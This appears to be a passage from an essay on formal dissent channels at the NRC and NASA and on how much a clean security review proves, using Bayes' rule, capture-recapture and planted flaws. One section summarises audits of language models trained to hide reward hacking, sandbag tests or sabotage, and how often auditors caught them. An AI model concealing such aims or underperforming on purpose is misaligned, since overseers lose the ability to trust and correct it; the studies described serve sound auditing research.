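Unlike IETF volunteers, who can walk away from a dispute, an engineer at a government agency may have to object to a decision by the person who sets their salary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and NASA both have formal channels for such objections.

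At the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, employees can refuse to concur with a draft document and put their reasons in writing. Once the agency has taken a position, they can file a differing professional opinion. A small panel that was not involved in the original decision examines the opinion, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the panel's seats. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal.

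Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both procedures. He argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than one of the earthquake limits in its licence, and that the plant should not run until its owner had dealt with this. The NRC replied that the expected shaking was within a higher limit that it had accepted for another fault. Peck filed his differing opinion in 2013, and the NRC rejected his final appeal in September 2014. It then made the file public, so outsiders could see that the two sides disagreed mainly about which limit applied, and could judge the NRC's reasons.

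In 2016 seven NRC engineers petitioned the agency as private citizens, using a procedure open to any member of the public instead of the internal channels. They were worried that nuclear plants might not detect a certain power supply fault that could disable safety equipment. An agency should want to know why its own specialists preferred the public procedure, even though their choice doesn't prove that the internal channels had failed.

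NASA strengthened its channel for dissent after the Columbia accident. Someone who disagrees with a decision can either agree to support it anyway or file a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, their different positions and their recommendations, and take it to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. Writing the facts down together is especially useful because it would expose a misunderstanding like the one about what the TLS group's first last call had decided.

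People can support a decision they still disagree with, as two NASA officials did before a shuttle launch in July 2006. Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the chief of safety, both recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on the external tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their disagreement but did not appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait on the International Space Station for rescue. Griffin knowingly accepted the risk of losing the shuttle. It returned safely, which is only weak evidence that he was right.

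These cases show that people use formal dissent channels, but not how many others kept quiet. An agency that receives few formal dissents may have few serious disagreements, or its employees may fear for their careers. It could learn more by asking employees in confidence whether they have ever held back an objection, and by checking what happened to the careers of people who raised one.

### What the record should keep

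A group that closes an objection over someone's protest should expect to hear it again, and the people who made the decision may have left by then. If the record reads only "discussed and rejected", their successors can't tell whether the reason for the rejection still holds. The pump company's record of the dispute over the delay might look like this.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original wording | "You're leaving us exposed for a week after you've fixed the problem" |
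| Strongest version | An attacker studies a new update to find the flaw it repairs, then attacks controllers that have not yet installed it |
| Decision | The objection is true, and the company accepts the risk |
| Reason | A malicious update that reached every pump at once would do more damage |
| Evidence | An estimate that staff would need several days to notice a malicious update |
| Who decided | The head of operations, who did not design the delay |
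| The objector's view | Disagrees, and would accept a limit of one day for urgent fixes |
| What would reopen it | Someone attacks a controller during the delay, or a drill shows that staff notice a bad update within a day |

The objector should confirm the strongest version of the objection, just as they do when someone first restates it. They should also write the entry for their own view. The company should record whether it rejected the objection as false or accepted it as true but not worth the cost of a change. In the second case, cheaper technology or a new type of customer could change the decision even without new information about the risk.

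With the last entry, the engineer knows what evidence would get another hearing, and the company can decline to repeat the discussion until somebody brings some. Resnick's chair did much the same by asking the hundred recruits for new information. The conditions should be fairly specific, because a phrase like "if circumstances change" lets the company decide afterwards that they haven't. They can't cover everything, so the company should still consider kinds of evidence that nobody foresaw.

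The TLS group could have used such an entry in November 2026, when Anthropic published its quantum algorithm for the lattices behind ML-KEM. A quantum computer large enough to run the attack could probably break the elliptic-curve half of a hybrid too, so a hybrid would add little protection against it, and the attack doesn't prove that the objectors were right about hybrids. The discovery does suggest that cryptographers understood these lattices less well than they had thought. That makes an attack by ordinary computers, which a hybrid would protect against, somewhat easier to imagine. If the chairs had recorded how much confidence in ML-KEM their decision assumed, the group could now check whether it still has that much.

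## What it means when reviewers find nothing

Suppose the pump company has repaired its update design and hires two new reviewers, who search it for six weeks and find no serious flaw. How strongly this suggests that the design has none depends on how likely the reviewers were to find one if it existed. Reviewers who worked badly, or who never saw the key storage records, could have written the same report.

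### Turning a clean review into a probability

Let *p* be the chance, before the review, that the design has a serious flaw. Let *d* be the detection rate, the chance that the reviewers find such a flaw if it exists. A review can come back clean because the reviewers missed a flaw, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or because the design has none, which has probability 1 − *p*. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a serious flaw after a clean review is:

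*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

| Chance of a flaw before the review | Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.3 | 41% |
| 95% | 0.8 | 79% |

With a detection rate of 0.3, the company has paid for six weeks' work and learned very little. The last row is for an owner who has good reason to expect a flaw. Sandia's red team succeeded against all 35 systems it tested, so the owner of a similar system should have been nearly certain beforehand that it had a flaw, and one good review that found nothing shouldn't have reassured them much.

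The formula also assumes that reviewers never report a serious flaw in a sound design, but some often do. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor looked for hidden quirks in language models, and with some prompts it reported one in an ordinary model about half the time. If reviewers raise a false alarm with probability *f*, the term 1 − *p* becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). With *p* at 50%, *d* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.5, a clean verdict leaves a 29% chance of a flaw instead of 17%, because such reviewers clear only half of sound designs. Investigating each reported flaw before counting it mostly avoids this problem.

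### When the search itself may have failed

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, with 228 people on board. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they later worked out what that silence meant.

Stone and colleagues gave the listening equipment a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range. They went no higher because manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. They put each beacon's chance of surviving the crash at 0.8. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 0.92 chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons could only survive or fail together, the chance was 0.72. They gave more weight to the second case and settled on 0.77, so their map gave a much lower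 probability to the areas the ships had covered.

The wreck was in an area the ships had covered thoroughly. Both beacons had apparently failed, and one that investigators recovered gave no signal even with a fully charged battery. Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed they had failed, and that map showed a high probability where the wreck lay. A new search in 2011 found the wreck within a week. Stone and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have estimated the wreck's location and the state of the beacons together.

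The pump company can do this with its reviewers. Suppose it thinks they are equally likely to be good, with a detection rate of 0.8, or useless, with a rate of zero. If *p* is 50%, a clean review leaves a 38% chance of a flaw. It also raises the chance that the reviewers are useless from 50% to 63%. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, ask the same question about software, namely whether a long series of successful tests means that the faults are absent or that the testing is ineffective.

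A second review helps most if it wouldn't fail for the same reason as the first. If a design has a 50% chance of containing a flaw and each review has a 30% chance of detecting it, one clean review lowers the chance of a flaw to 41%. A second clean review lowers it to 33% if the two reviews' misses are independent, but leaves it at 41% if both teams overlook the same things.

Reviewers also have to recognise a failure when they cause one. Bertolino and Strigini point out that a tester who checks only the output can approve a run that corrupted the program's internal state. For example, a reviewer who checks only whether a controller rejects a forged file might not notice that the file has changed the stored version number.

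### Estimating what two reviewers missed

The pump company's reviewers did find some minor flaws. Working separately, one found 12 and the other found 10, with 6 on both lists. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations, in a method called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12 flaws, or half. If that reviewer also found half of all the flaws, then 10 is half of the total:

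estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two lists contain 16 different flaws, so an estimated 4 remain unseen. The estimate is rough because there are so few flaws. A standard approximation puts the total between 16 and about 25. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend giving a range for this reason.

The calculation assumes all the flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose a design has 10 easy flaws, each of which a reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each reviewer finds 11 flaws, and about 8.3 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 15, which implies that the reviewers have missed only about one flaw, when they have actually missed about 16.

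Shared blind spots have a similar effect. Two engineers with the same training, or two copies of one language model, will find many of the same weaknesses and miss the same others, which makes the search look more complete than it was. Overlap is also misleading when reviewers compare notes before finishing their lists. The search can look less complete than it was when reviewers have different specialties. A cryptographer and an expert on office procedures may list few of the same weaknesses even if each has found nearly everything in their own field.

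In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues tested the method on documents whose defects were already known. Professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected requirements for a cash machine, a parking garage and satellite support software. The researchers formed every possible group of two or more inspectors and compared each group's estimate with the true number of defects.

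The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a median error of 5% to 16%. The company's estimate of 4 unseen flaws is therefore best treated as a warning that at least a few remain.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also found that the method underestimated the number of defects, and improved it with a correction based on experience. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a 2004 survey by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found many evaluations of the method but too little experience of using it in practice.

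The method can't estimate how many serious flaws the design has from this review. Nobody found one, so there is no overlap between the reviewers' findings and the formula divides zero by zero.

### Planting flaws to see who finds them

An owner can also measure the detection rate by planting flaws before the review and counting how many the reviewers find. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for software in 1972. The pump company might plant ten serious flaws in the reviewers' copy of the design, for example by deleting the rule that the two signatures must come from different keys. If the reviewers find eight, the company can estimate *d* at 0.8. But ten is a small sample, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If *p* is 50% and the reviewers find no real flaw, the chance that the design still has one is then between 3% and 36%.

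AI researchers have used planted flaws to test audits of language models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams detected the aim.

Later results have varied widely. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a team five models, two of which performed worse on tests than they could. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly. It suspected all three harmless models, and the only model it was willing to deploy was one of the two that underperformed. With another 80 hours and more tools, it classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues say they tested too few models to estimate a detection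 rate.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. A researcher working with an automated auditor correctly distinguished three saboteurs from two harmless models within two hours. But the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, and the automated auditor's overall report and scores exposed only one. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when the auditor summarised thousands of transcripts. Anyone who receives a clean summary should therefore ask whether a person has read the most worrying records behind it.

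Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. An automated investigator could make ten guesses about each model, and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation, and 58% with the best additional tool. How the researchers had trained the models mattered just as much. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22% on the hardest. If *p* is 50%, a clean audit would leave a 33% chance of a hidden behaviour in the easiest kind and 44% in the hardest. An owner therefore can't assume that a reviewer's detection rate for one type of flaw applies to other types.

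Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. The software engineer John Musa raised this objection to planting bugs in programs, and METR was not surprised that auditors caught the behaviours in the early experiments, which were broad and easily triggered. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that the narrow training they used may leave traces that a naturally occurring problem would not. But planted flaws can also be harder to find, because the people who plant them may try to fool the auditors, as those who prepared the models for Taylor and colleagues did, while nobody is trying to hide an accidental fault.

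Using real mistakes avoids most of this difficulty. The defects in the NASA inspections were the document writers' own mistakes, and some came to light only later in development. The pump company could give its reviewers an old design whose flaws emerged after an earlier review, as long as they have never heard of the design.

Someone also has to check that a planted flaw is really there. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from the AuditBench collection and found that only 7 reliably showed their planted behaviour. An auditor who found the behaviour in 6 of those 7 models, and in none of the others, would have a detection rate of 86%, or 46% if all 13 were counted.

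### When to stop looking

Reviewers often stop when new flaws become rare. If they find 8, 4, 2 and 1 flaws in successive weeks and the number keeps halving, they can expect to find about one more. Such projections are less accurate than capture-recapture, according to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014). Reviewers also find fewer flaws when they get tired or run out of ideas. A company can check for this by having a new person review the design with a different method for a few days. If the newcomer quickly finds three more flaws, the search should continue.

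Nuclear engineers have a stricter rule for testing software. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss a system that had to shut down a reactor safely, with a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. To be 99% confident of this, its owner needed 4,603 realistic tests in a row without a failure, because a system that fails 1 time in 1,000 would pass them all only about 1% of the time:

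(1 − 0.001)⁴⁶⁰³ ≈ 0.01

If the system fails a test, the engineers must repair the fault and start a new series of tests. Repeating a series of the same length isn't strict enough, because even a bad system will eventually pass. Littlewood and Wright make the length of the new series depend on when the failure occurred. After a failure on the first test, the system has to pass 6,634 more. After a failure on the 1,000th it has to pass 5,635, and after one on the 4,602nd only 2,033. An early failure is evidence against the whole system, and it still counts after the engineers repair the fault.

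Security reviewers can use the same principle. If a red team finds a serious flaw on its first morning, the company should probably plan a longer review after the repair. But the numbers don't apply to security, because the reactor tests were a fair sample of the conditions the system would meet, whereas an attacker looks for a condition that nobody tested.

The company should also compare its reviewers' effort with an attacker's. Two people working for six weeks spend about 480 hours. Suppose anyone searching has a 1 in 3,000 chance per hour of finding a particular flaw. The reviewers then have about a 15% chance of finding it, while an attacker who spends ten times as long has about an 80% chance. The reviewers could do excellent work and still miss a flaw that a patient attacker would probably find.

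### When a clean review goes out of date

For software that must be extremely reliable, Bertolino and Strigini count only the testing done after the last change, because nobody can be sure that a particular repair improved the program. This may be too strict for a design under review. If the company changes the file format, the reviewers' work on key storage is probably still valid.

A change made after a clean review still adds risk. Suppose the review left a 17% chance of a serious flaw, and the company then adds recovery keys, with a 10% chance of introducing one. The combined chance is about 25%. The company should identify the claims that depend on the change and have someone review them again.

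A review can also go out of date even if the design hasn't changed. Reviewers of lattice-based signatures before November 2026 could hardly have been expected to find the quantum algorithm that Anthropic published that month. New attack methods and cheaper AI reviewers give an attacker a better chance of finding a flaw that an earlier team missed. A clean review should therefore carry a date as well as a version number, and the design's owner should repeat it when better methods are available.

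### What a clean review should publish

The statement "An independent team found no serious flaws" leaves out nearly everything a water utility would need to judge the result. The pump company could publish the following.

| What to publish | The pump company's entry | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and later changes | Version 3, with recovery keys added after the review | Whether the result still applies |
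| Scope and refused access | All the supporting claims except custody, because the company withheld its key storage records | Which claims nobody tested |
| Effort | Two people, 480 hours | How the search compares with an attacker's |
| Minor flaws found | 6 by the first reviewer only, 4 by the second only, 6 by both | Roughly how many remain |
| New minor flaws each week | 8, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0 | Whether the search was still producing results |
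| Planted serious flaws | 8 of 10 found, with 1 false alarm | The detection rate |

The overlap between the reviewers' lists is easy to leave out, because a final report normally merges them. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) gives a way to estimate defects without the overlap, though the results are expected to be less precise. After the review, the company should also describe the planted flaws so that readers can judge whether they resemble real ones.

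If a company cites an absence of incidents as evidence, readers need to know how hard it looked for them. METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers.

The scope entry is the most awkward to publish, because it could show an attacker where nobody has looked. But leaving it out would let the utilities believe that someone had checked how the company stores its keys. The company would do better to let the reviewers see those records before publishing anything.
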